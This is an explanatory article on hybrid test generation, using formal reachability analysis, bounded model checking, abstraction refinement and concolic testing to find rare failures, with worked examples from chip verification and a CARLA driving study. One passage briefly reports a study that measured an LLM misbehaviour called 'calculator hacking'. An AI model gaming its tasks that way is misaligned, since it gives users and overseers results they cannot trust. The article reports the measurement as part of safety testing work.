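# Using formal reachability analysis to direct the testing of AI systems

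## Why sampling misses rare failures and what reachability analysis adds

Hybrid test generation is a method of finding rare failures in complex systems. An engineer writes a simplified formal model of the system and its surroundings, small enough for a program to examine every situation the model can reach. The program returns sequences of events that lead to failure in the model, and the engineer runs those sequences on the full system in simulation to see whether it fails too. The method comes from chip design, and researchers now apply it to driving systems, aircraft and language-model agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools). These systems contain a learned component, which is a part produced by training, such as an image classifier or the language model itself. The system under test is the full system, including the learned component.

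Most testing of these systems relies on sampling instead. Testers run the system many times on inputs like those it will receive in use, and count the failures. Sampling finds common failures quickly, but the number of runs needed to find a failure grows in inverse proportion to how often it occurs.

### What a clean test record proves

If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. When p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of seeing no failure in a million runs is about e⁻¹, or 37%. It takes three million runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

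The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n clean runs. If the probability of a clean record is set to 5%, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of test campaigns of n runs. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. After a million clean runs, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

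Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

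Language models face the same problem, with far more use after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Passing all 1,000 queries in a test set only bounds the failure rate below 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts test results into operational risk by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A model with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ has a better than one in three chance of passing a million test runs without a failure, but at a billion queries a day it would fail an expected 1,000 times a day.

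Developers have responded with larger and more realistic samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Even above that threshold, the estimates can be wrong. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour they call calculator hacking but later measured 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. They still regard stress tests as crucial for risks in the far tail.

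The 3/n rule also assumes that testing has found no failures, whereas a real tester finds failures, fixes them and continues testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule for that situation. After every run, the procedure updates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not seen before. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester may stop as soon as it drops below a chosen threshold. The basic procedure assumes independent draws from the distribution of real use, and an extension allows for known differences between the test distribution and the real one. The procedure determines when to stop, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to find rare failures. A failure with probability 10⁻⁶ still takes a million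 runs, on average, to appear once. A low bound also does not identify the failures that remain.

### Reachable states in a small example

Reachability analysis instead determines whether the system can get into a bad situation at all. For example, a car with a camera-operated emergency brake drives towards a stationary obstacle from 25 metres away. At each time step, the image classifier either detects the obstacle and the car stops on the spot, or misses it and the car moves 10 metres closer. A run ends when the car stops or collides.

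A *state* describes the situation at a given moment by the car's distance from the obstacle, which can be 25, 15, 5 or −5 metres, and whether the car is moving or stopped. A negative distance means that the car has hit the obstacle. A *transition* is a permitted step from one state to the next, such as the step from "15 metres, moving" to "5 metres, moving" after a miss. A *requirement* is a condition that every run should satisfy, which here is that the distance always stays above zero. A *reachable state* is one that some permitted sequence of inputs leads to from a permitted start.

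To find the reachable states, a program lists the starting state, adds every state one transition away, then every state one transition from those, and continues until a round adds nothing new. In the example, it stops with seven of the eight combinations, leaving out "−5 metres, stopped" because a run ends at the collision. "−5 metres, moving" is on the list, so a collision is reachable. The program then follows the transitions back to the start to recover the steps that led there, which are three misses in a row. These steps form a *witness trace*, the sequence that a formal tool returns to show that a target state is reachable.

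Suppose the classifier has a 1% chance of missing the obstacle in each frame, independently of the other frames. The collision takes three misses in a row, so its probability is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a million random runs have a 37% chance of never showing it. The exhaustive search found it in seven states without using the miss rate, which is an advantage when that rate isn't well known. Real misses are seldom independent, since an obstacle that a classifier misses in one frame looks much the same in the next, so three misses in a row may be far more likely than one in a million. The search returns the same trace whether or not the misses are independent, so the trace doesn't show how often the collision would happen. Estimating a failure rate from targeted tests takes further statistical work.

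### Models that allow too much or too little

The seven-state model is an *abstraction*, a simplified formal model of the system and its surroundings that is feasible to analyse exhaustively. Whether a result about the model also holds for the real system depends on how their behaviours relate. A real car needs room to stop, so it may still hit the obstacle if its classifier first detects it at 5 metres. The model above has no such run, so proving something safe in the model would not prove it safe on the road.

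An engineer can fix this by letting the car in the model stop anywhere from 0 to 10 metres after a detection. If the real car always stops within 10 metres, the model now covers all of its stopping distances, and possibly some that never occur. A model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones is an *over-approximation*. If no run of an over-approximation violates the "always" requirement, no run of the real system does either, because the check covers every real run. But a violation in the model may be one of the impossible behaviours. For example, the repaired model has a collision after two misses and a late detection at 5 metres. If the real car can stop in 3 metres, it would stop with 2 metres to spare, and the trace would be *spurious*, meaning that the system under test cannot reproduce it.

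An under-approximation contains only real behaviours, but not all of them. Any violation in it is therefore real, but finding none proves nothing about the behaviours left out. A batch of simulator runs is an under-approximation of everything the simulated system could do, so testing can demonstrate a failure but not safety. Many hand-made abstractions are neither over- nor under-approximations, because they leave out some real behaviours and add some impossible ones. Neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict from them carries over to the real system without a further check.

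Over-approximation also has a practical drawback. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, note that formal verification has traditionally over-approximated the environment and that this has worked well, for example on device drivers. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect it to produce so many spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

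### Measuring how close a run comes to failure

Formal tools need the requirement in a language with an exact meaning. Temporal logic is a family of such languages for describing how quantities change over time. Using its "always" operator, we can write the requirement as "always d > 0", where d is the distance. A run satisfies this formula if d is above zero at every moment.

A bare yes or no gives a search nothing to steer by, since a run that stops 5 metres short counts the same as one that stops 25 metres short. The *robustness value* supplies the missing margin. It is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. For "always d > 0" it is the smallest value that d takes during the run. ("Always more than 5 metres", a braking requirement that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical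 Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use as an example, works the same way with the smallest value of d − 5.) The seven-state model has four possible runs:

| Classifier outputs | Distances in metres | Robustness value | Probability at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect | 25, 25 | 25 | 0.99 |
| miss, detect | 25, 15, 15 | 15 | 0.0099 |
| miss, miss, detect | 25, 15, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.000099 |
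| miss, miss, miss | 25, 15, 5, −5 | −5 | 0.000001 |

Each further miss lowers the robustness value by 10 and makes the run about a hundred times rarer, so 99% of random samples fall in the first row. A search can reach the lower rows by keeping whatever lowered the robustness value and varying it again. Most *falsification* works this way: it searches for an input that makes the system violate a stated requirement, without trying to prove that none exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe many such searches in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which an optimiser uses only the system's inputs and outputs to look for inputs that push the robustness value below zero. They write that purely random search can be inefficient or even intractable where failures are rare.

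Guided search also has weaknesses. Corso and colleagues note that the robustness value can change abruptly, and that variables with large numerical values can mask the others. A classifier adds ranges of inputs over which the robustness value stays flat. Brightening an image slightly changes nothing about the run until the classifier's output flips, so until then the robustness value doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. The search space is enormous too. Dreossi and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

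### Dividing the work between analysis and simulation

Unlike sampling, exhaustive analysis misses nothing in the model, but the model has to stay small. One car in the example has eight combinations of distance and motion. Ten such cars have 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and adding speed, steering or weather would multiply that number further. Engineers call this growth state explosion. Formal tools can handle somewhat larger models by processing large sets of states in a single step, but a full vehicle simulator containing a neural network is normally far too complex for them to analyze.

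Chip engineers knew about both limits. In *A Survey of Hybrid Techniques for Functional Verification*, Bhadra, Abadir and colleagues (2007) describe simulation as the mainstay of industrial practice because it works on practically any design. It finds the easy bugs, then finds fewer because engineers struggle to construct inputs that reach the interesting corner cases. Formal analysis can in principle find every bug in a design model, but state explosion limits the size of model it can handle.

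A hybrid uses the formal analysis to choose inputs for the simulator. The analysis covers every behaviour of a small abstraction and returns witness traces. An engineer or a program then turns each trace into exact simulator inputs, a step called *concretisation*. For the braking car, this means setting everything the abstraction left open, including speed, road surface, kind of obstacle and light. The simulator then runs the full system on those inputs. If the system violates the requirement, the tester has found a failure in simulation and the steps that produce it. If there is no violation, the trace may be spurious, or the details chosen during concretisation may be wrong.

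A spurious trace, or false alarm, blocks a proof until somebody refines the model, but in test generation it only wastes some simulation time. A tester can therefore use an abstraction too crude to prove anything, as long as a fair share of its traces lead to real failures. However, a hybrid campaign that finds no failure has not shown that there is none, because, as Bhadra and colleagues state, combining a formal technique with an incomplete one always gives an incomplete technique. They also report a more damaging objection to several of the early methods, which is that turning an abstract trace into a real one can be as complex as formally verifying the entire original machine. Designers can often suggest how to fill in the details, but then part of the method is manual.

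### The component that the model cannot describe

Concretisation is hardest where the trace depends on a learned component. Seshia and colleagues observe that most traditional uses of formal verification involve a precisely known system, such as a C program or a circuit description. Analysts model such a system by leaving out irrelevant detail, but a trained neural network has no obviously irrelevant detail to leave out. They can prove some properties of small networks directly from the weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this.

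It is also unclear what a description of correct behaviour would contain. A specification for a module that tells humans from other objects would have to define what a human looks like in terms of pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls writing a formal specification for such perception modules extremely difficult, if not impossible. It instead states the requirement for the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues also recommend. For example, the requirement that a car keep its distance is easy to formalise and does not mention the classifier.

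That avoids the problem of specification, but the abstraction still needs a rule for what the classifier outputs and when. The braking example allowed either output at every step, regardless of the image. Its witness trace (miss, miss, miss) is therefore a list of outputs, but a simulator needs a scene. The tester has to find a combination of obstacle, road and lighting in which the actual classifier misses the same object three times in a row, and the abstraction doesn't indicate where to look or whether such a scene exists. Assuming that the classifier is always right would avoid this search, but the collision would then be unreachable in the model, and the analysis would generate no test for it.

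## How a reachability query becomes a test in chip and software verification

In chip verification, the formal tool and the simulator can often read the same circuit description. A witness trace then lists the input bits for each clock cycle, so turning it into a test is mostly reformatting. The method works best under these conditions, and several of them no longer hold when the system includes a learned component.

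### Asking for a counterexample

To get a test that reaches a target state, an engineer gives a formal tool the claim that no run ever reaches it. If the claim is false, the tool returns a counterexample, a run that reaches the target. *HyPFuzz* (Chen, Kande and colleagues, 2023), which presents a test generator for processors, writes this as cover(p) = ¬assert(¬p), which means that some run makes p true exactly when the assertion "p is always false" fails. Bhadra and colleagues describe the same method on a small model of a processor pipeline. Claims that pipeline hazards (conflicts between instructions that overlap in execution) never occur produced instruction sequences that trigger those hazards.

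Listing states one by one, as in the braking example, soon becomes impractical. Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001), in *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving*, put the limit for early tools of that kind at under a million states. A circuit with about twenty latches (memory cells of one bit each) already has that many. Bounded model checking avoids the list by describing all runs of k steps in a single formula:

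Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, u₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Target(sₖ)

Here sᵢ is the state after i steps, uᵢ is the input at step i, and ∧ means "and". Init is true of permitted starting states, Trans is true when the input leads from the first state to the second, and Target is true of the states the engineer wants to reach. Engineers call this construction unrolling because the formula contains one copy of the circuit's transition rule for each step.

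The tool then passes the formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds a solution, the values of u₀ to uₖ₋₁ are the test. If it shows that there is none, no run of exactly k steps reaches the target, and the tool tries a larger k. The solver sets some variables, works out which others those values force, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction, rather than trying every combination of inputs. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it is fast on many real circuits. The citation for a 2018 award for the technique, reproduced in lecture slides from TU Graz (2024), credits it with turning model checkers, the formal tools that search a system's states, into a standard tool for hardware verification.

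### A circuit that needs three exact inputs

For example, a circuit might read one 16-bit number per clock cycle and store a stage number, which starts at 0. The input 14972 moves the circuit from stage 0 to stage 1, 37349 from stage 1 to stage 2, and 1202 from stage 2 to stage 3, where a design error corrupts the circuit's output. Any other input, or any input at stage 3, returns the circuit to stage 0.

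Each number has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so three random inputs reach stage 3 with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 281 trillion. At a million attempts a second, a simulator would need almost nine years on average to reach it. Measuring how many inputs match would not help a random search either, because only one of the 65,536 possible first inputs moves the stage above 0.

The problem is tiny for the solver. The formula has no solution for k = 1 or k = 2 because no path of one or two transitions leads from stage 0 to stage 3. With k = 3, Target(s₃) requires stage 3 at the end, and the only transition into stage 3 starts at stage 2 with input 1202, so u₂ = 1202 and s₂ = 2. In the same way, the only transition into stage 2 gives u₁ = 37349 and s₁ = 1, and the only transition into stage 1 gives u₀ = 14972 and s₀ = 0, which matches the permitted start. The solver deduces these inputs from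 the constants in the formula.

### Proving that a target is unreachable

The queries with k = 1 and k = 2 had no solution, although stage 3 is reachable. A query with no solution therefore rules out only runs of that length. Ruling out runs of every length takes a further argument. The simplest is *k-induction*, which the textbook chapter *SAT-Based Model Checking* covers. The solver first checks that no run reaches the target in its first k states. It then checks that k consecutive states outside the target, wherever they begin, never lead into the target on the next step. If both checks succeed, no run of any length reaches the target.

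Suppose the example circuit stores its stage in a three-bit register. The register could hold the values 4 to 7, but the circuit starts at 0, and every transition from a value in the range 0 to 3 leads to a value in the same range. Induction with k = 1 proves that the values 4 to 7 never occur.

Such proofs matter because chip teams measure testing by coverage. Branch coverage, for example, counts the outcomes of "if" statements in the circuit description that the tests have exercised. Some outcomes are impossible, and without a proof of this, engineers may spend days looking for a test that does not exist. For each uncovered point, the formal tool that Chen and colleagues used returns "reachable" with a trace, "unreachable", or "undetermined" if it runs out of time. Engineers can exclude only the unreachable points. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis*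 (2026) strictly requires that no reachable point be excluded.

A wrong assumption about the inputs is enough to violate that condition. If an engineer told the tool that inputs to the example circuit never exceed 30,000, stage 2 would become unreachable in the model, and the proof would exclude the real fault from testing.

### Replacing one comparison with a neural network

Now suppose the second input is a camera image, and the circuit moves from stage 1 to stage 2 when a trained classifier N labels the image a stop sign. The test "u₁ = 37349" becomes "N(u₁) = stop sign". The solver can still find that the first input is 14972, that N must then output "stop sign", and that the third input is 1202. But it can no longer get the second input directly from the formula, because no constant in the formula describes an image of a stop sign.

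If N took a 16-bit number, an engineer could run it on all 65,536 inputs and put the accepted ones into the formula. There are far too many possible images to do that. The remaining exact option is to write the network into the formula as arithmetic. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs the larger of that sum and zero, so every unit adds a choice between two cases. A thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases. A solver can rule out many of them together, but this is not guaranteed.

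Arithmetic slowed solvers down even in circuits. Clarke, Biere and colleagues checked a 16-bit multiplier one output bit at a time. One solver took less than a second for each of the four lowest bits but 5,128 seconds for the fourteenth. Another solver took at most 226 seconds for any bit. These times are from 1990s machines, and multiplying by a network's fixed weights is easier than multiplying two unknown numbers. But a large network contains millions of such multiplications, and the solver also has to consider separate cases between its layers.

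Even if the solver finds a solution, it might be useless as a test. The formula doesn't describe which images a camera can produce, so the solver may return coloured noise that gets the label "stop sign".

When part of a chip is too hard to analyse, engineers' standard approach is to treat it as a black box, an arbitrary component whose outputs can take any value. Shen, Chen and colleagues, in *Efficient Coverage Optimization with Formal-Guided Testcase Generation in UVM Verification*, report that this produces false alarms when the black box is a multiplier or a cache. The tool reaches its target using an output that the real part would not give, so the resulting test misses that target in simulation. They fixed this for the multiplier by replacing the black box with a simplified multiplier. They could do so because the correct output of a multiplier, unlike that of a stop-sign classifier,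 has a short definition.

### Random simulation first, formal search for the rest

Formal search is slow per target, so engineers use it sparingly. *An Effective Guidance Strategy for Abstraction-Guided Simulation* (De Paula and Hu, 2007) assumes an order of work that is still typical. Engineers first run random simulation to reach the easy targets, then use a formal tool on the rest, since only a formal tool can prove a target unreachable. If neither method resolves a target, they use information from an abstraction to guide the simulator.

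HyPFuzz automates the switching. Its random part is a *fuzzer*, which runs test inputs, keeps those that cover something new, and alters them to make more tests. A scheduler compares the fuzzer's rate of new coverage points per second over its last 100 tests with the formal tool's rate so far. When the fuzzer's rate falls below the formal tool's, the scheduler picks an uncovered point in the part of the processor with the most uncovered points and sends it to the formal tool. The resulting trace becomes a new starting input for the fuzzer.

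One target was an interrupt in CVA6, an open-source processor. The interrupt requires the same bit to be set in two control registers. There are 229 control registers, and only 4 of 1,146 instructions can write to them, so a random instruction writes to a given register with probability 4/(1,146 × 229), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues square this to get 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for both registers. A long program has a better chance of writing to both because it contains many pairs of instructions. Still, 72 hours of fuzzing and more than 200,000 programs did not trigger this interrupt or two similar ones.

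The formal tool found a path in 20 seconds. A converter extracted three instructions from the values at the processor's instruction input. One builds the bit pattern, and the other two write it to the control registers. The converter then added instructions to set up and end the program. The fuzzer could cover the other two interrupts by changing a byte of this test, because their bits are in the same registers.

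Unrolling slows down as k grows because each step adds another copy of the circuit to the formula. To reach deep targets, tools therefore restart the search from states they have already reached. *Smart simulation using collaborative formal and simulation engines* (Ho, Shiple and colleagues, 2000) combines formal engines with a commercial simulator that runs deep into a design. On industrial designs, this combination reached up to six times as many coverage states as random simulation and identified most of the unreachable ones.

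*An Experience of Complex Design Validation* (Agbaria, Carmi and colleagues) describes a version at Intel that searches only with the solver. Engineers name intermediate goals, such as "queue a quarter full" and "queue half full". The solver finds a run to the first goal, then starts again from the state it reached, so the time grows roughly linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Restarting makes the search incomplete. It can miss a reachable failure, because the run to a goal may end in a state from which that failure cannot be reached.

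Their experiment with a planted bug shows this drawback. The bug appeared only after a 20-line table had filled up and wrapped around. Ordinary unrolling didn't get past the eighth line in 20 hours. Restarting from one run per goal filled the table but missed the bug. Restarting from three different runs per goal, which meant 3⁶ = 729 searches over six goals, found it at a depth of 142 cycles. The same tool found three real bugs in that block, two of them critical, that many weeks of simulation and ordinary formal checking had missed.

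### Enlarging the target

A tool can also work backwards from the failure. *On Combining Formal and Informal Verification* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 1997) starts with the set B₀ of bad states and computes B₁, the states that can reach B₀ in one step, then B₂, the states that can reach B₁ in one step, and so on until memory runs short. The simulator then only has to reach the last set, since every state in it has a known route to failure. Engineers call this *target enlargement*.

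In the three-number circuit, B₀ is stage 3, B₁ is stage 2 and B₂ is stage 1. Two random inputs have a one in 4.3 billion chance of reaching stage 2, but one random input has a one in 65,536 chance of reaching stage 1. At a million attempts a second, a simulator reaches stage 1 in a fraction of a second, and the formal tool then supplies the last two inputs.

Computing backward steps on a full design soon exhausts memory, so later tools computed them on an abstraction and guided the simulator toward states with fewer steps left to the target. This guidance can slow the search, because the abstraction may contain a route that doesn't exist in the full design and leads the simulator into a dead end. In tests by De Paula and Hu on part of a USB controller, random simulation reached four targets in 20 to 68 seconds on average. The usual guidance methods were slower on all four, sometimes by a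 factor of more than a hundred.

They then changed the search so that it kept promising states at every distance and sometimes backed up to an earlier one. This beat random simulation on five of six harder targets, even counting the time to analyse the abstraction. For two of the five, random simulation found nothing in more than 100 hours per run, while the guided search took about 3 and 20 hours on average. The evidence from two others is weaker, because De Paula and Hu later noticed that, after a fix to the model's clocks, an ordinary formal tool found both in under five minutes without guidance.

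### Concolic testing

*Concolic* testing, a related method developed by software testers, gives the solver one path at a time. It combines concrete runs, which use actual values, with symbolic reasoning, which treats inputs as unknowns. In *QUEBS*, Ahmed and Mishra trace the method to two software tools, DART and CUTE, and apply it to circuits. A concolic tool runs the program on some input and records the condition at each branch. It keeps the conditions up to a chosen branch, reverses that branch's condition, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the result. It then runs the program on that input and repeats the process.

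On the three-number circuit, the first run uses inputs 0, 0, 0 and records that the first input was not 14972. Reversing that condition gives 14972, 0, 0 for the second run, which reaches stage 1 and records that the second input was not 37349. After the second and third conditions are reversed in turn, the fourth run reaches stage 3. Bounded model checking found the same inputs in one query at k = 3, but its formula had to cover every possible path of that length.

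The method's weak point is choosing which branch to reverse. A tool that reversed the last comparison first would spend its early runs elsewhere, and a program with n independent branches can have 2ⁿ paths. Ahmed and Mishra limit how often the tool may select each branch, and lift the limit when a run covers a branch for the first time. The number of solver calls then grows at most polynomially with the number of branches, but the tool may miss an input that exhaustive search would find. Hybrid software fuzzers such as Driller save effort by using symbolic reasoning only when the fuzzer has stopped making progress.

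When a program contains a neural network, a concolic tool can avoid analyzing the network by fixing its output at the value from the actual run and solving for the other inputs. To reach a branch that requires a different output, the tool still has to find an image that produces that output.

### What the chip studies measured

In an early comparison, *A Study in Coverage-Driven Test Generation* (1999), Benjamin, Geist and colleagues generated tests for a modern processor from a formal model and compared them with tests from existing methods. The model-based tests covered about 50% more of the model's transitions with less than a third of the instructions. This result measures coverage efficiency and gives little evidence of how many bugs the older tests would have missed.

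Chen and colleagues ran HyPFuzz three times, for 72 hours each, on each of five open-source processors, and compared its coverage and bug finding with those of random testing and TheHuzz, the fuzzer it contains. On average, HyPFuzz covered 1.72% more branch points than TheHuzz and 4.73% more than random testing. It found all 11 vulnerabilities that TheHuzz had reported, about three times faster on average, though it was slower to find a few that very short programs expose. It also found three new vulnerabilities, all in CVA6. Sampling with feedback was therefore enough to find 11 of the 14, and formal search helped find the other three.

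One of the three shows why the fuzzer is still needed. CVA6 returned undefined values when a program read performance counters that did not exist. All the counters in that group shared one coverage point. The formal tool stops after finding one path to a coverage point, and that path may lead to a harmless counter. The fuzzer varies the formal test, which makes it likely that some test reads a faulty counter.

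The most recent CVA6 comparison is the 2025 study by Shen and colleagues. Their method takes uncovered points from simulation, generates instruction sequences for them with a formal tool, and adds those sequences to randomly generated programs. They report these shares of branches covered:

| Method | How it chooses tests | After 3 days | After 8 days | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
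| RISC-V Torture | random | 79.47% | 79.64% | run by Shen and colleagues |
| RISCV-DV | random within constraints | 94.19% | 94.20% | run by Shen and colleagues |
| TheHuzz | fuzzing | 88.68% | 90.00% | copied from Chen and colleagues |
| HyPFuzz | fuzzing and formal search | 94.78% | 95.50% | copied from Chen and colleagues |
| Shen and colleagues | random within constraints and formal search | 99.38% | 99.91% | run by Shen and colleagues |

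Shen and colleagues present the result mainly as a gain of 4.41 points over HyPFuzz, but the HyPFuzz figures come from another machine and simulation setup. RISCV-DV is the better baseline because it ran in the same setup. RISCV-DV gained 0.01 points between the third day and the eighth, so more random tests of the same kind would have added almost nothing.

Formal search may not account for the whole difference of 5.71 points. Shen and colleagues ran RISCV-DV with its published settings, but corrected those settings in their own method after finding that the generator could produce only one of three memory page sizes. A failed formal trace revealed the problem, but a tester could have corrected the settings without a formal tool. They also waived coverage points that the formal tool proved unreachable, which raises the percentage if waived points are left out of the total. They report 100%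 on four kinds of coverage after ten days. They report no new bugs, so the study shows that random tests left parts of the processor unexercised, but not that those parts were faulty.

These problems are common in the field. *SoK* (2026), a review of hardware fuzzing, finds that industry has not yet widely adopted the technique. Its conditions for a fair comparison include fixed versions of the tested designs, shared collections of known bugs, and experiments that remove one part of a tool at a time. Some testers have begun to give the uncovered points to a language model. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), the model proposes assertions, tests and input constraints, which guide a fuzzer. This method needs no solver, but a language model's failure to produce a test does not prove that the point is unreachable.

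### When the trace comes from a simplified design

HyPFuzz gives the formal tool the processor's own description. Many designs are too large for that, so the trace comes from an abstraction and must be concretised, which means finding inputs that make the real circuit follow it. Bhadra and colleagues record the objection that concretisation can be as hard as verifying the whole design. It is itself a reachability problem on the real circuit. The trace narrows the search by fixing the number of steps and part of the state at each step, but in the worst case the remaining search is as hard as the original problem.

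The standard way to handle spurious traces is counterexample-guided refinement, which uses each one to improve the abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the process in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). The tool builds a coarse abstraction, searches it for a trace to the target, and checks whether the real design can follow that trace. If it can, the trace is a test. Otherwise the tool finds the step where the real design departs from the trace, makes the abstraction more detailed there, and searches again.

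For example, an abstraction of the three-number circuit might merge stages 1 and 2 into one state, "in progress". The input 14972 leads into this state and 1202 leads from it to stage 3, so the tool returns a two-step trace. On the real circuit, 14972 leads to stage 1, where 1202 resets the circuit. The trace is spurious because its first step arrives in stage 1 but its second step leaves stage 2. Splitting the merged state removes this trace, and the next search returns the correct three inputs.

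Refinement helps when a few distinctions are enough to decide the question, because the tool then never has to analyse the whole design at once. The conference version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) includes a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches, whereas listing every state is feasible only up to about twenty latches.

Abstraction refinement fails when the target depends on most of the design, because each round adds detail until the abstraction is nearly as large as the original. De Paula and Hu tried a refinement tool on four USB targets, and it ran out of memory on two of them. On two Ethernet targets, it either ran out of memory or could not find a new distinction to add.

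It also fails when the tool cannot decide whether a trace is spurious. In the circuit with the classifier, the second step of the abstract trace requires an image that N labels a stop sign. A tester can run N on thousands of images, and if N labels one of them a stop sign, that image completes the test. If N labels none of them a stop sign, such an image may still exist, so the tester cannot conclude that the trace is spurious or identify a failed step at which to refine the abstraction.

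## Generating driving and flight scenarios from an abstract model

A driving simulator removes part of the difficulty with images, because it draws the camera pictures from the positions and movements of the cars. The formal tool only has to supply a traffic situation, so the abstraction can leave out images and describe only where the cars are and how they may move.

VIVAS, a testing framework developed with funding from the European Space Agency, works this way. It was first used on space systems. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a self-driving car in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Interfuser, an agent that ranked second on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time, drove the car. It uses a trained network to interpret data from three cameras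 and a laser scanner.

### The four stages of VIVAS

The first stage produces abstract scenarios from a formal model, here a three-lane highway with three cars travelling in the same direction. The *ego car*, which represents the car under test, stays in the middle lane and cruises at 5 metres per second, Interfuser's top speed. The other two cars may change lanes, accelerate and brake freely within set limits. Each transition covers one second.

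The model has no camera or classifier. Its ego car has access to the exact positions of the other cars and brakes if it is about to hit one. Another rule keeps cars in the same lane more than 7 metres apart. A collision is therefore unreachable in the model, so the formal tool cannot produce a trace that ends in one.

Goyal and colleagues request traffic patterns instead. They place a grid of three by three cells around the ego car, which occupies the middle cell. Each of the other two cars can be in any of the eight remaining cells, which gives 64 arrangements. A scenario is one arrangement followed later by another, so there are 64² = 4,096 scenarios, of which they selected 144 as interesting. For each one, they give the model checker nuXmv the claim that the sequence never occurs:

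¬F(car1 = A₁ ∧ car2 = A₂ ∧ X F(car1 = B₁ ∧ car2 = B₂))

F means "at some point", X means "from the next step", and A₁ to B₂ are cells of the grid. As in chip verification, a counterexample to the claim is a witness trace, which lists the movements that take the two cars through the first arrangement and then the second.

In the second stage, concretisation, VIVAS translates the trace into a script for each of the other cars, for example "drive 2.6 metres at 3 metres per second, move one lane to the left, then stand still for a second". The translation adds details that the model lacks. Lanes in the model have no width, and a car changes lane in a single step. In CARLA, the script gives a car 9 metres to change lane, because shorter lane changes failed at these speeds. The ego car has no script and receives only a starting point and a destination.

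One abstract scenario corresponds to many concrete ones. Goyal and colleagues ran each abstract scenario three times, with the other two cars starting 3.5 metres behind the ego car, level with it, or 3.5 metres ahead. All runs took place at noon in clear weather.

In the third stage, CARLA simulates the drive. Each run took about three minutes, whereas nuXmv averaged less than ten seconds per trace. The whole experiment took about 22 hours.

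The fourth stage is a monitor, a program that checks the recorded run. It determines whether the other cars went through the planned arrangements and whether the ego car hit a car in front of it. There are four possible outcomes:

- The run followed the plan and had no collision. The system passed the test.
- The run followed the plan and had a collision. The system failed in the situation that the tester wanted to examine.
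- The run left the plan and had no collision. The planned situation remains untested, and the model or the translation may need correcting.
- The run left the plan and had a collision. The system failed, but in a situation that the tester had not planned.

Only runs that followed the plan count towards coverage.

### What the 432 runs found

The model checker found a trace for all 144 scenarios. The simulations gave these results:

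| Starting position of the other cars | Runs | Followed the plan | Collided | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m ahead | 144 | 68 | 3 | 2 |
| Level with the ego car | 144 | 73 | 17 | 4 |
| 3.5 m behind | 144 | 45 | 54 | 19 |
| Scenarios with at least one such run | – | 81 | 61 | 25 |

CARLA reproduced 81 of the 144 scenarios from at least one starting position. Runs collided in 61 scenarios, but only 25 of these had a run that both followed the plan and collided. In the other 36, the only runs that collided had left the plan.

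The starting position had a large effect. Of the 74 collisions, 54 happened when the other cars started behind the ego car, and only three when they started ahead of it. The last column adds up to 25, so each of the 25 scenarios produced its planned collision from only one of the three positions. If the testers had run every scenario only from the level start, they would have found only four of the planned collisions. A test built from a trace can therefore have the right traffic pattern and still miss the failure because of a detail chosen during concretisation.

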